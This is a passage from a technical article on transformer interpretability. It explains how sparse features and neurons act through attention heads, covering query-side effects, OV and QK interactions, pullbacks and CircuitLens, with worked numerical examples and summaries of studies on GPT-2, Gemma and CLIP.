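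Two small changes to the decoder vector produce different errors. In both cases, the head's value map copies the first two axes, so the head also writes the feature's own content to the last position.

| Decoder vector | Logit profile (A, B, C) | Attention on first position | Logit of A minus logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no active feature | none | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.953 | 1.81 |
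| (0, 0.1, 1) | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.953 | 1.52 |
| (0.1, 0, 1) | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.953 | 2.10 |

With the decoder vector $(0,0.1,1)$, the top token in the profile is B. The feature does copy a little of B to the last position, which adds 0.29 to B's logit, but the shift in attention has an effect several times larger, and A's logit is still 1.52 higher than B's. With $(0.1,0,1)$, the top token is A, and A does become more likely, but the copied content accounts for only 0.29 of its 2.10 lead over B. The rest comes from the shift in attention.

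A profile can thus be flat, show the wrong effect, or show a real effect but omit a larger one. An analyst may discard a feature with a flat profile as meaningless. If the profile shows the wrong effect, someone may amplify the feature and get the opposite of what they wanted. An omission is probably the hardest failure to notice, because the obvious test is to remove the feature and see whether the listed token becomes less likely, which it does.

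A different token list would not fix the flat profile in the table, because the feature's effect depends on what the first position holds. If the two positions swapped contents, the same feature at the same strength would favour B by 1.81. If the feature were active at both positions, both scores would rise by 3 and the feature would have no effect on attention. The effect is also not proportional to activation. Doubling the activation to 6 raises the attention to 0.998 but the gap only to 1.99.

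Calculus gives the general form. Suppose a feature is active at position $s$, and a head at a later position $t$ attends back to it. Leaving normalisation aside, a small increase in the feature's activation changes the head's output at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{output}_t}{\partial z_i} = \underbrace{a_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, d_i}_{\text{copied content}} + \underbrace{a_{t,s}\, \frac{q_t \cdot W_K d_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\, \big(W_{OV}\, x_s - \text{output}_t\big)}_{\text{shift in attention}} .$$

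The attention term points from what the head is already copying towards what it would copy from position $s$ alone. The decoder vector $d_i$ affects the term's size and sign, but the surrounding text determines its direction.

### S-inhibition heads

The best-documented case of this kind in a real model involves whole heads rather than sparse features. Wang and colleagues studied unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference is 3.56. Researchers still use the task as a testbed, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a sparse-feature audit of the same model.

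To find out what produces this difference, Wang and colleagues used a technique they call path patching. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the replacement affect only chosen routes through the model. They began with the routes that run from a head to the logits without passing through another head. Only a few heads, all in the final layers, had a large effect. Three of these, the name movers, attend from the last word to the earlier names and copy the names they attend to. On average they give 59% of their attention to the correct name.

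Next, the researchers patched only the routes into the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) stood out. When the researchers replaced the output of these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these four the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) because the heads normally keep attention away from the subject's name. The heads write at the last position, so their output is on the query side.

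These results fit the argument closely, because the S-inhibition heads have little direct effect on the relative logits of the two names but a large indirect effect through where later heads attend. However, path patching measured only the logits of those two names, so it doesn't show what a full token readout of the heads' output would look like.

The content of that output is more informative. Wang and colleagues found that it carries two signals, one for the subject's name and one for the position where the name first occurred. They built sentences in which either signal or both pointed to the wrong person, and patched in the S-inhibition outputs from those sentences:

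| Name signal | Correct position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are average logit differences, and a negative one means that the model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average. Inverting the position signal alone makes the difference negative, while inverting the name signal alone only halves it. The position signal is therefore stronger, but a token list can't express it well because a position in a text isn't a vocabulary item. Wang and colleagues could not determine exactly how the model encodes position. The encoding seems to be relative rather than absolute, because adding text before the sentence had almost no effect.

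The name signal could produce the wrong-effect failure. If a readout of the signal showed "John", an analyst might conclude that the heads promote "John", when in fact they make "Mary" more likely.

The induction heads in the same circuit have a role that even a correct list of the tokens they promote would omit. Induction heads usually find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, and the ones in this circuit do so on repeated random tokens. In this task, their output also helps give the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John".

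The third step of the argument may not always hold, because a change in what one head copies may have little effect on the output, even if that head normally contributes the most to it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

### Neurons that switch heads off

MLP neurons are closer to SAE features than heads are, because each neuron adds one fixed direction to the stream in proportion to its activation. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that control how much a head attends to the first token. In the copy of GPT-2 medium they examined, the vector that the median head copies from the first token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so a head adds little to the stream when it attends mostly to the first token.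 If a neuron raises the first token's share of a head's attention from 50% to 90%, whatever the head copies from the other tokens shrinks to a fifth of its size.

The first token's key is the same in every text, so the search needed only weights and that one key. For each neuron and head, Gurnee and colleagues computed

$$h = w_{\text{out}}^\top\, W_Q^\top\, k_{\text{first}},$$

where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the direction the neuron writes, scaled to length 1. A high score predicts that the neuron will turn the query towards the first token. They compared the scores with those of random directions, which is the comparison needed to rule out the slight effect that almost any direction has.

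The researchers then tested one of the top candidates on text. This was neuron 3594, which had the highest score of any layer 4 neuron for one head in layer 5. They deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input, at the current position only, and left the rest of the model alone. Where the neuron had been active, attention to the first token fell and the norm of the head's output increased. The paper shows five more examples of neurons that activate or deactivate heads.

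This is a documented query-side effect. The deletion isolates it well because the neuron could influence the head only through the input that the researchers changed. The experiment measured the head's attention and the length of its output, so it doesn't show how much the final prediction depends on these neurons. A token list wouldn't describe what such a neuron does, because the neuron reduces whatever the head would otherwise have copied, which may be a name in one text and a bracket in the next.

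### Other causes of a flat profile

None of this works in reverse. Several kinds of feature have flat profiles for reasons that have nothing to do with attention.

Later MLPs can also read a feature's direction and, like heads, can use directions that don't match the vocabulary. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "primary" feature in Gemma, later layers probably converted one kind of content into another, although the experiment doesn't separate the effects of MLPs from those of heads.

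Neurons in a model's last MLP are the clearest counterexamples, because no attention layer follows them. Gurnee and colleagues found one there whose effects on the logits varied less across tokens than those of any other neuron in the model, despite its large weights. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* explains such neurons by their effect on the final normalisation. It tests this by measuring how much the loss changes when a neuron's activation is fixed at its average, with and without the normalisation factor held constant. Holding the factor constant changed the result little for 100 random neurons, but for six neurons with flat profiles it made the change in loss much smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of what it was otherwise.

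The same study describes neurons that raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency. These neurons act directly on the output, but the top of such a neuron's list would probably be common or rare tokens with no shared meaning. The logit profile contains the neuron's whole function and looks unreadable only to someone searching for a topic.

Both the confidence neurons and LLaMa2's attention sink write into directions that the unembedding ignores, so a feature's writing into them isn't evidence for or against an attention role. Some of Gemma 2 2B's SAE features in these directions barely affect confidence, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* suggests, but doesn't test, that they may carry the attention-sink signal instead. These features come from the end of the model's last layer, so a sink signal there could only be left over from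 earlier layers.

Dense features (in that study, those active on more than 10% of tokens) can be hard to interpret for other reasons. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which doesn't correspond to any group of words. Others seem to change their meaning with the context. One opposed pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers amplified features of this pair, a judge model could usually match the resulting text to examples from the same context. It rated 4.3% of those cases unclear, compared with 71.1% when the examples came from other contexts. Both kinds of information would be useful in queries and keys, so some dense features may well steer attention too.

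The last possibility is noise. An SAE can learn a direction that the model doesn't use, because the direction reduces reconstruction error. There is evidence against this for dense features. When researchers removed those features' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense features, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the activations. Nobody has run a comparable check on most features with flat profiles.

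Showing that a feature affects attention therefore requires separate evidence. Multiplying the feature's decoder vector by a head's query or key weights should give a large result compared with random directions. Removing the feature from that head's input should change where the head attends, and this should in turn change the output. Gurnee and colleagues tested the weights and the change in attention for neurons, and Liu and Deng have since ablated SAE features to test for effects on attention.

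### Better readouts

One could object that the logit profile is a poor readout because it multiplies a direction from the middle of the model by a matrix meant for the final layer's output. A readout that accounted for the layers in between might make the flat profiles readable.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, develops a readout of this kind called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it computes how a small change to the stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at one position would change the final stream at that position and every later one, and averages the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

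$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying a decoder vector by $J_\ell$ before the unembedding gives a new token profile that improves on the ordinary logit profile. The new profile includes the effects of later MLPs and of content that heads copy to later positions. In the study, it contains meaningful words in layers where the ordinary profile is uninterpretable.

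If the derivatives treat the attention patterns as fixed, the attention term in the formula above disappears and only the copied content remains. In the three-token example, the feature with decoder vector $(0,0,1)$ then appears to have no effect. The feature with $(0,0.1,1)$ appears to favour B by 0.29, but it actually favours A by 1.52.

Letting the attention patterns vary restores the attention term, but averaging over texts can cancel it. Suppose the first position holds A's content and the second holds B's in half of all texts, and the order is reversed in the other half. When the feature starts from zero, the derivative of the gap between A and B is $+1$ in half the texts and $-1$ in the other half, so the average is zero. Real text is less symmetrical. If a head usually fetches names, the average for a feature that steers it may lean towards names in general, which would be a useful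 hint. It still wouldn't show which name the feature brings in on a given prompt, or that the feature does so by moving attention.

The study reports that its qualitative results hold when attention patterns are frozen during the calculation. We would expect this if changes in attention mostly cancel in the average, so it is not evidence that those changes are unimportant on individual prompts.

Trained readouts can make a feature's token profile readable without revealing that attention is involved. The tuned lens, for example, fits a linear map that predicts the model's output from an intermediate layer. If a query-side feature is usually active just before a certain token, the map can learn to associate the feature with that token. It helps less with a key-side feature, because that feature affects predictions at later positions.

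Many features stay unreadable even under the better readout. The study applied the Jacobian lens to SAE decoder vectors and measured the kurtosis of each profile, which is high when a few tokens stand out. Most features had low kurtosis. Excluding features that simply promote the next token, the share that passed the study's threshold peaked at about 15% of the SAE's features. Features with low kurtosis included one for the loop variable in a counting-down for-loop, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and one for section headers in academic papers. Their top tokens were unrelated to what activates them. The study describes such features as syntax and bookkeeping that the model has no reason to put into words. A marker for the first digit of a page range could plausibly help a later head find that digit, but the kurtosis of its profile can't show whether it does.

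## Features whose content is moved to another position

A feature can affect a later position without changing where any head attends, because heads that attend to the feature's position copy and transform some of what it wrote. Token profiles miss this at both positions. The source feature's logit profile describes its content before the head transforms it. A feature at the later position may respond to what the head moved there, but its embedding profile scores only the token at its own position.

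### The OV interaction

Recall that feature $i$, active at position $s$, contributes $a_{t,s}\, z_i\, W_{OV}\, d_i$ to a head's output at a later position $t$. Multiplying the weight-based part of this vector by the unembedding gives the OV-corrected logit profile:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, d_i .$$

The corrected profile lists the tokens that the feature would promote at $t$ through this one head, while the plain profile, $W_U\, d_i$, applies to the prediction at $s$. Each feature has a separate corrected profile for every later head, so a feature written after layer 5 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero) has 72 of them. For heads like the name movers, which copy a name more or less unchanged, the plain and corrected profiles should agree. Other heads can transform the same content so that it has quite different top tokens, or none.

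Now take a feature $j$ in a later layer, which reads the stream at $t$ with its encoder vector $e_j$. The contribution of feature $i$ to that reading, through this head, is

$$a_{t,s}\; z_i\; \underbrace{e_j^\top\, W_{OV}\, d_i}_{\text{OV interaction}} .$$

The OV interaction depends only on weights, while the attention weight and the activation depend on the prompt. When the interaction is positive, the source feature pushes the target feature towards being active, and when it is negative, the source feature suppresses the target. Replacing $e_j$ with a token's unembedding vector gives that token's score in the OV-corrected profile, so the two readouts are the same calculation with different targets.

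Liu and Deng's framework has no corresponding calculation for the OV circuit, so some features that fail their test for a readable profile could have a readable OV-corrected one.

There is some evidence that the OV route can carry much of a direction's effect. A task vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to make a model perform a task without examples. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) passes such vectors through the OV circuits of all the heads and adds the combined result back into the stream, which restores much of the task vector's performance gain. A task vector is not a sparse feature, though, so the experiment doesn't show how many features work this way.

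### An example with "Aunt"

A small model shows what each readout picks up. Its residual stream has three dimensions and its vocabulary has three tokens, "Aunt", "Jane" and "said". The embeddings are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0)$. The unembedding vectors are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0.4)$. One head moves whatever is on the first axis to the third:

$$W_{OV}\,(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (0,\, 0,\, x_1).$$

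The source feature has decoder vector $d = (1,0,0)$ and is active with strength 1 on "Aunt". The target feature, in a later layer, has encoder vector $e = (0,0,1)$. There are four token lists that an analyst could compute:

| Readout | Formula | Aunt | Jane | said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's logit profile | $W_U\, d$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source's OV-corrected logit profile | $W_U\, W_{OV}\, d$ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
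| Target's embedding profile | $W_E\, e$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target's embedding profile, taken back through the head | $W_E\, W_{OV}^\top\, e$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The plain logit profile suggests that the source feature makes the model write "Aunt" again. The corrected profile gives "said", which is a sensible continuation of "Aunt Jane" but doesn't show that the feature's content came from an earlier token. The target's embedding profile is flat.

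The OV interaction, $e^\top W_{OV}\, d = 1$, connects the target feature to "Aunt", and the last row of the table shows the same connection as a token list. The target feature becomes active when this head has moved the content of "Aunt" from some position. To conclude that the previous token was "Aunt", the analyst also has to know that the head attends to the previous token, because its OV weights would be the same if it attended five tokens back.

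Attention also determines whether the target feature activates. Suppose the target has a bias of −0.5. On "Aunt Jane", if the head at "Jane" gives "Aunt" 90% of its attention, the target's reading is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so it is active. At 30%, the reading is −0.2 and the target stays off, even though the weights are the same.

The GPT-2 feature that fires on the "ole" in "Carole" presumably depends on a transfer of this kind.

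### Pulling an encoder vector back through a head

Dunefsky and colleagues introduced a way of doing this with transcoder features in 2024. They start from the destination and work backwards:

1. Run the model on a prompt where the target feature is active at position $t$, and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Split the target's reading into the contributions of earlier heads and transcoder features. Split each head's contribution by source position, so that position $s$ contributes $a_{t,s}\, e_j^\top W_{OV}\, x_s$.
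3. Regroup this as $a_{t,s}\,(W_{OV}^\top e_j)\cdot x_s$. The vector $p = W_{OV}^\top e_j$, which they call a pullback, reads the stream at the source position just as an encoder vector would.
4. Take the dot product of $p$ with the decoder vectors of earlier features, which gives the OV interactions, or multiply $p$ by $W_E$ to see which tokens would most activate the target if the head attended to them.
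5. Repeat the procedure from whatever contributed most, and keep only the paths with the largest contributions at each step.

Working from one target also keeps the calculation small. The GPT-2 transcoders have 24,576 features per layer, so a single head has about 600 million possible OV interactions between two layers. A pullback reduces this to one dot product per earlier feature. All pullbacks through a head lie in the same 64-dimensional subspace, because the value vector has only 64 entries. If two source features differ only in directions orthogonal to that subspace, their OV interactions through that head are identical.

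The procedure usually ends at features in the first MLP, whose embedding profiles tend to be readable. The analyst can then describe a context-dependent feature by the tokens that would activate it through each head. The method leaves out the query and key side.

### Guessing features without seeing the text

To test the method, Dunefsky and colleagues picked nine features at random from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each one responds to without reading any text that activates it. They could refer to prompts and tokens only by number. In most cases they also avoided checking which first-layer features were active on the prompt, because those features nearly reveal the text.

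One of the nine features depended on a whole phrase. At the position where it fired, the strongest contributions led back to "interview" and "interviewed". Two positions earlier, the pullback through a layer 2 head matched first-layer features for "In". Three positions earlier, a pullback through a layer 4 head matched features for "allegations", "allegedly" and "reportedly", and an ordinary feature at the same position led back to "said". The same two heads gave the same matches on a second prompt. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on phrases like "said in an interview", of which an embedding profile could at best have shown the word "interview". The texts that activated the feature most were consistent with this guess, without notable exceptions.

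Some pullbacks did not fit the guess. Another head at the word before "interview" matched features for "gest" and "sector", and on two other prompts a head linked the feature to elections. The researchers had to decide which matches to believe, but the text could not influence their decision.

The citation feature described earlier offered a better check. Many of the texts that activated it had a comma between surname and year, as in "(Poeck, 1969;", but the circuits contained no comma feature. When the researchers removed the comma from "(Leisman, 1976;", the feature's activation fell only from 12.5 to 12.1, so it was correct to leave the comma out of the circuits.

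They graded five of their nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. This is encouraging, but only a few of the successes give much evidence about moved content. One was about a feature that fires on the word "All" whatever comes before it, and another was a correct guess that a feature was largely uninterpretable.

One of the failures was a feature that depended very heavily on attention heads. The guess was that it fires on phrases like "with a total estimated". Many of the texts that activated it most strongly fit this guess, but many that activated it more weakly were quite different. Dunefsky and colleagues say that pullbacks through attention tended to be harder to interpret than other connections. So the method works least well on some of the features for which an analyst would most want it.

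Token profiles can also miss context in less obvious ways, as with a feature for "caught". Path analysis attributed its activation almost entirely to the current token, which would make an embedding-based reading look complete. But the feature's activation on "caught" was 20.0 in "He was caught" and 0.8 in "He caught the ball". The researchers looked specifically for contributions from "was" and found only mild ones. The transcoders were part of the problem. When they replaced all the earlier MLPs, the two activations were 16.5 and 9.0, so the substitute model had lost much of the distinction that the circuit was meant to explain.

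### Start years and end years

The same study's clearest use of OV interactions is on prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next token should be a two-digit number above 37. The last token is always "17", so it can't determine which numbers a feature should promote, and an attention head has to bring the start year to that position.

Dunefsky and colleagues took the layer 10 features whose activations varied most over 100 such prompts. On these prompts, the features received their strongest input through head 1 of layer 9, from first-layer features for two-digit numbers. They then looked at the OV interactions through that head without any prompt, and the strongest ones again came from features with two-digit numbers high in their embedding profiles. Only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

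They then scored each possible start year for each of these features by taking the ten first-layer features with the largest interactions and adding up their embedding profiles, weighted by the interactions. For the three features that varied most, the highest-scoring start years were those for which the feature promotes later years and suppresses earlier ones. The plain logit profile gives only the end years that a feature promotes. Combined with the start years from the OV calculation, it gives something close to a rule for which end years the feature promotes given the start year.

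Earlier work had already found the circuit and identified the head. Otherwise, an analyst would have had to search all the heads that could carry the start year.

### Attribution to heads and source tokens at scale

CircuitLens, the companion method to WeightLens, automates this kind of tracing. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the contribution of each head and source token from step 2 of Dunefsky and colleagues' procedure, and apply it to many texts per feature:

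1. Collect 100 texts that activate the feature. The standard version samples them from the feature's whole range of activations, with extra weight on the rare, strong ones.
2. For each text, compute the contribution of every pair of attention head and source token, and keep the pairs that are statistical outliers.
3. Mask the text, leaving only the token where the feature fires and the source tokens in those outlier pairs.
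4. Cluster the texts by what contributed to the activation. Two texts are similar if they share many of the same upstream features and the same heads attending the same distance back.
5. Have a language model describe each cluster from the masked texts and then merge the descriptions.

A feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the masking helps. The words it fires on have no clear pattern until the masking leaves only the tokens that contributed through attention. Those tokens reveal a pattern that no list of current tokens could express: each word refers to something the text has already mentioned or has marked with "the", "this", "former" or "latter".

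Another feature, in layer 21, has a cluster in which it fires on incidental tokens ("and", "our", "in" and "the") in texts about anatomy. The upstream features in this cluster include ones for body parts and joint diseases, and the feature contributes to predictions such as "knee" after "flexion in". Someone who saw only the tokens it fires on would probably take it for a feature about function words.

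A flat or random embedding profile doesn't prove that an attention head is responsible. For example, the Gemma feature for "all" whose profile begins with "Penh" gets much of its input from an earlier feature at the same position.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the resulting descriptions with those on Neuronpedia and those from MaxAct\*, a variant of MaxAct, both of which are based on activating text alone. In the table below, responsiveness is high when texts that match the description activate the feature more than random texts do. The numbers are averages over the ten layers they tested, for the version of CircuitLens that uses only the input side.

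| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct\*, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| CircuitLens, 24 million tokens | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

On the same large corpus, CircuitLens scored higher on clarity than MaxAct\* in all ten layers. Its purity was only slightly higher overall, and was lower in five of the layers. With about a hundredth of the text, it roughly matched the baselines on clarity but fell well below them on the other two measures. The smaller corpus may not be the only cause of that drop, because the small-corpus version sampled from the whole range of activations and the large-corpus version only from the top.

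Tracing activations back through heads seems to make descriptions more precise, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the tracing, because CircuitLens also clusters the texts and gives the describing model different instructions. The study doesn't test these changes separately. The gains by layer are also not quite what one would expect from a method for capturing context. Clarity improved most over MaxAct\* in layer 0, from 0.49 to 0.80, although only one attention layer comes before those features. In layer 12, which has many of the most context-dependent features, clarity rose only from 0.17 to 0.27.

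The clustering can also split a single concept. One feature responds to colour words, mostly for clothing. The settings that Golimblevskaia and colleagues normally used produced one cluster for white clothes and another for green or black containers. A grey mouse and a blue frock belonged to neither cluster.

None of the methods predicted well how changing a feature would alter the model's output, with all of them scoring between 0.02 and 0.07 on the measure for this. CircuitLens has an optional output side, which traces a feature's contributions to the next 15 tokens the model generates, again with attention patterns held fixed. In the deeper layers, most of the influence falls on the first of these tokens, but some features help produce longer phrases. One fires on words such as "on" and contributes to "the basis of". Unless the feature fires again during the phrase, its contribution to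 the later words has to travel through attention.

### Neurons in CLIP

The same problem arises outside language models, where it is easier to measure. CLIP is an OpenAI model that maps images and captions into one shared space, so a photograph of a dog lands near the text "a photo of a dog". Its image encoder is a transformer with one position for each patch of the image and one extra position, the class token. The output comes from the class token alone, so whatever a neuron writes at a patch can reach the output only through an attention head.

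Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, summed a neuron's contributions over all later heads. If $w$ is the direction that the neuron writes, $p_s$ its activation at position $s$ and $P$ the matrix that maps the class token into the shared space, the second-order effect is

$$\phi = \sum_{\text{later heads } h}\; \sum_{s}\; p_s\, a_s^{(h)}\; P\, W_{OV}^{(h)}\, w .$$

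The product $P\, W_{OV}^{(h)}\, w$ is the counterpart of an OV-corrected logit profile, with $P$ replacing the unembedding. The direct effect, which corresponds to the plain profile, was already known to be nearly constant across images in CLIP's MLP layers.

To measure how much these effects matter, the researchers replaced the effects of all the neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 training images, then tested how well the model classified the ImageNet validation set. In a 12-layer CLIP model, accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of the images, and replacing it with the average for the other images changed accuracy little.

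For layer 9, Gandelsman and colleagues also replaced the neurons' activations with their averages, which lets every later layer respond. Accuracy was then 52.3%, compared with 29.6% after removing the second-order effects. They attribute the gap to self-repair, in which other parts of the model make up for what is missing, as happened when Wang and colleagues knocked out GPT-2's name movers. The 29.6% figure therefore measures what the neurons contribute through the heads in the intact model, while the 52.3% figure is a better guide to what the model would do without those neurons.

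Heads have different OV matrices, so one neuron could contribute in many directions. In CLIP, approximating each neuron's effects with a single direction, scaled for each image, left accuracy almost unchanged, although this explained only 48.2% of the variance in the effects for layer 9. A short list of texts could therefore describe each neuron. One neuron's list includes "snowy" and "frost", and others combine unrelated concepts such as ships and cars.

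It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. In CLIP, everything relevant ends up at one position, whereas in a language model each position makes its own prediction and can pass content on to later ones. A feature in a language model may have different effects through different heads, and a single summary direction would hide those differences.

### Attention, shared transfers and longer paths

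All these calculations either take the attention pattern from a real input or leave it out. A large OV interaction means the source feature would strongly affect the target feature if the head attended to the source. But the head may never do so in texts where both features matter, in which case the transfer doesn't happen. Conversely, a modest interaction can matter a great deal if the head gives the source nearly all its attention and the source feature is strongly active.

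Several heads can also share one transfer, or take turns at it. In the citation example, information about the year reached the semicolon through a layer 5 head on one prompt and through a layer 2 head on another. An analyst who inspected only one of these heads would underestimate the connection. The total over heads that read the same version of the stream is

$$z_i \sum_h a_{t,s}^{(h)}\; e_j^\top\, W_{OV}^{(h)}\, d_i ,$$

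which again needs the attention weights. Adding up the OV interactions without them would treat every head as equally attentive to the source. Heads can even cancel. If one has an interaction of 1 and another of −1, and both attend equally to the source, the feature contributes nothing to the target through the pair.

Content can also pass through more than one head. If a first head moves it to an intermediate position and a second head picks it up there, the interaction becomes

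$$e_j^\top\, W_{OV}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, d_i .$$

The number of such products grows rapidly with the number of heads in the path. GPT-2 small has eight attention layers, with twelve heads each, between a feature in its first MLP and one in layer 8. That gives 96 paths through one head, 4,032 through two and 96,768 through three. Allowing any number of heads, including none, gives $13^8$, or about 816 million. A path through several heads can also go through different intermediate positions, and these counts exclude paths where an MLP changes the content between heads.

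There are too many paths to read, so Dunefsky and colleagues prune them greedily, keeping a fixed number of the largest at each step. This works well when one or two heads move most of the content. When a dozen heads each move a small part of the same content, all of them can fall below the cutoff, and the circuit then leaves out the transfer even though its total effect is large.

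## Scoring pairs of features through query and key weights

The OV calculations take the attention pattern as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one position rather than another. The pattern depends on attention scores, and each score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. The head's query and key weights determine how much each pair can contribute.

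### Expanding the attention score

An SAE splits the stream at position $t$ into

$$x_t = \sum_i z_{t,i}\, d_i + b + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $b$ is the SAE's decoder bias, which is the same at every position, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the reconstruction error. The head's weights turn each decoder vector into a short query vector and a short key vector, and do the same to the bias:

$$q_i = W_Q d_i, \qquad k_j = W_K d_j, \qquad q_b = W_Q b, \qquad k_b = W_K b .$$

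Some models, including GPT-2, add biases of their own to queries and keys, and these go into $q_b$ and $k_b$. Leaving normalisation aside, and writing $u$ for the position that receives attention, the score becomes

$$\text{score}_{t,u} = \underbrace{\sum_i \sum_j z_{t,i}\, z_{u,j}\, s_{ij}}_{\text{feature–feature}} + \underbrace{\sum_i z_{t,i}\, s_{ib}}_{\text{feature–bias}} + \underbrace{\sum_j z_{u,j}\, s_{bj}}_{\text{bias–feature}} + \underbrace{s_{bb}}_{\text{bias–bias}} + \underbrace{E_{t,u}}_{\text{errors}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

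The number $s_{ij}$ is the QK interaction between feature $i$ on the query side and feature $j$ on the key side. It depends only on weights. Multiplying it by the two features' activations in a prompt gives the pair's QK attribution, which Anthropic has computed for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other $s$ terms have the same form, with the bias in place of one or both features. Liu and Deng derive this expansion but leave out the error terms.

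If 50 features are active at each of two positions, the double sum has 2,500 terms for a single head. The error term $E_{t,u}$ contains every product that involves $\varepsilon_t$ or $\varepsilon_u$. It cannot be divided among pairs of features, and its size has to be measured on text.

For a given query position, adding the same amount to every key position's score doesn't change the softmax output. The feature–bias and bias–bias terms don't depend on $u$, so they cancel (unless the model uses rotary embeddings, discussed below). The bias–feature term remains, and it makes a feature attract attention from every later position, whatever is active there.

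*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attention head in the second layer of GPT-2 small that attends to square brackets regardless of the current token. They attribute this mainly to a bias term that attends to the features for "[" and "]". An analyst who looked only at pairs of features would miss this term.

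### An example with two features on each side

Suppose a head has two-dimensional queries and keys, and ignore the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Two features matter on the query side and two on the key side. Their QK interactions are:

| | $k_1 = (1,0)$ | $k_2 = (0,3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $q_1 = (2,0)$ | 2 | 0 |
| $q_2 = (0,1)$ | 0 | 3 |

The largest interaction is between $q_2$ and $k_2$, so someone who read only the weights might expect the head to attend to positions where the second key-side feature is active.

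In an example prompt, the first query-side feature is active at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. One earlier position has the first key-side feature at strength 1, and another has the second at strength 1. The scores are $2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$ and $1 \times 1 \times 3 = 3$, so the head gives 73% of its attention to the position with the first key-side feature and 27% to the other. If the second query-side feature were active at strength 2, the second position's score would be 6 and it would receive 88% of the attention. The weights rank the pairs by how much they could contribute, but which pair contributes most in a given prompt also depends on how strongly the features are active.

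### Why the signs mean little

Subtracting 10 from the second entry of both keys gives $k_1 = (1,-10)$ and $k_2 = (0,-7)$. The interactions for $q_2$ change from 0 and 3 to −10 and −7, so the pair that had the largest interaction in the table now has a strongly negative one. On the original prompt, the scores become −6 and −7. Their difference is still 1, so the head still divides its attention 73% to 27%.

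A negative interaction therefore doesn't show that one feature steers attention away from another. An entry's effect depends on how it compares with the others in its row, since they share the same query-side feature. Liu and Deng use this invariance to explain why the average scores in Llama-3.1-8B are negative in almost every layer, even though the model's heads presumably direct attention as well as any other model's.

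The invariance is exact for the full attention scores of a query, but only approximate for the interactions. If every entry in row $i$ rises by $c_i$, the score at position $u$ changes by

$$\Big(\sum_i z_{t,i}\, c_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j z_{u,j}\Big).$$

The second factor is the total feature activation at the key position. The change cancels in the softmax only if this total is the same at every position, and in real text it may vary.

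If the second key-side feature in the example is active at strength 2 instead of 1, and everything else stays as it was in the original prompt, the original keys give scores of 4 and 6, and the second position gets 88% of the attention. The shifted keys give scores of −6 and −14, and the first position gets more than 99.9%. A row of uniformly negative interactions can therefore turn attention away from positions with a lot of total activation.

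In Liu and Deng's simulated softmax, each key consists of one feature at a fixed strength, so all the totals are equal and the invariance holds exactly. The same constant may not be harmless when several features are active at different strengths.

### Normalising features alone or in context

Gemma and Llama normalise the stream by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned gain. An analyst can fold the gains into $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but not the division. Call the interaction that results from Liu and Deng's separate normalisation of each decoder vector $s_{ij}^{\text{alone}}$. The pair's actual contribution on a prompt is

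$$\frac{z_{t,i}\,\lVert d_i\rVert}{\lVert x_t\rVert}\cdot\frac{z_{u,j}\,\lVert d_j\rVert}{\lVert x_u\rVert}\; s_{ij}^{\text{alone}} .$$

Each fraction is the length of what the feature writes divided by the length of the stream at that position. If both fractions are a tenth, the pair contributes a hundredth of $s_{ij}^{\text{alone}}$.

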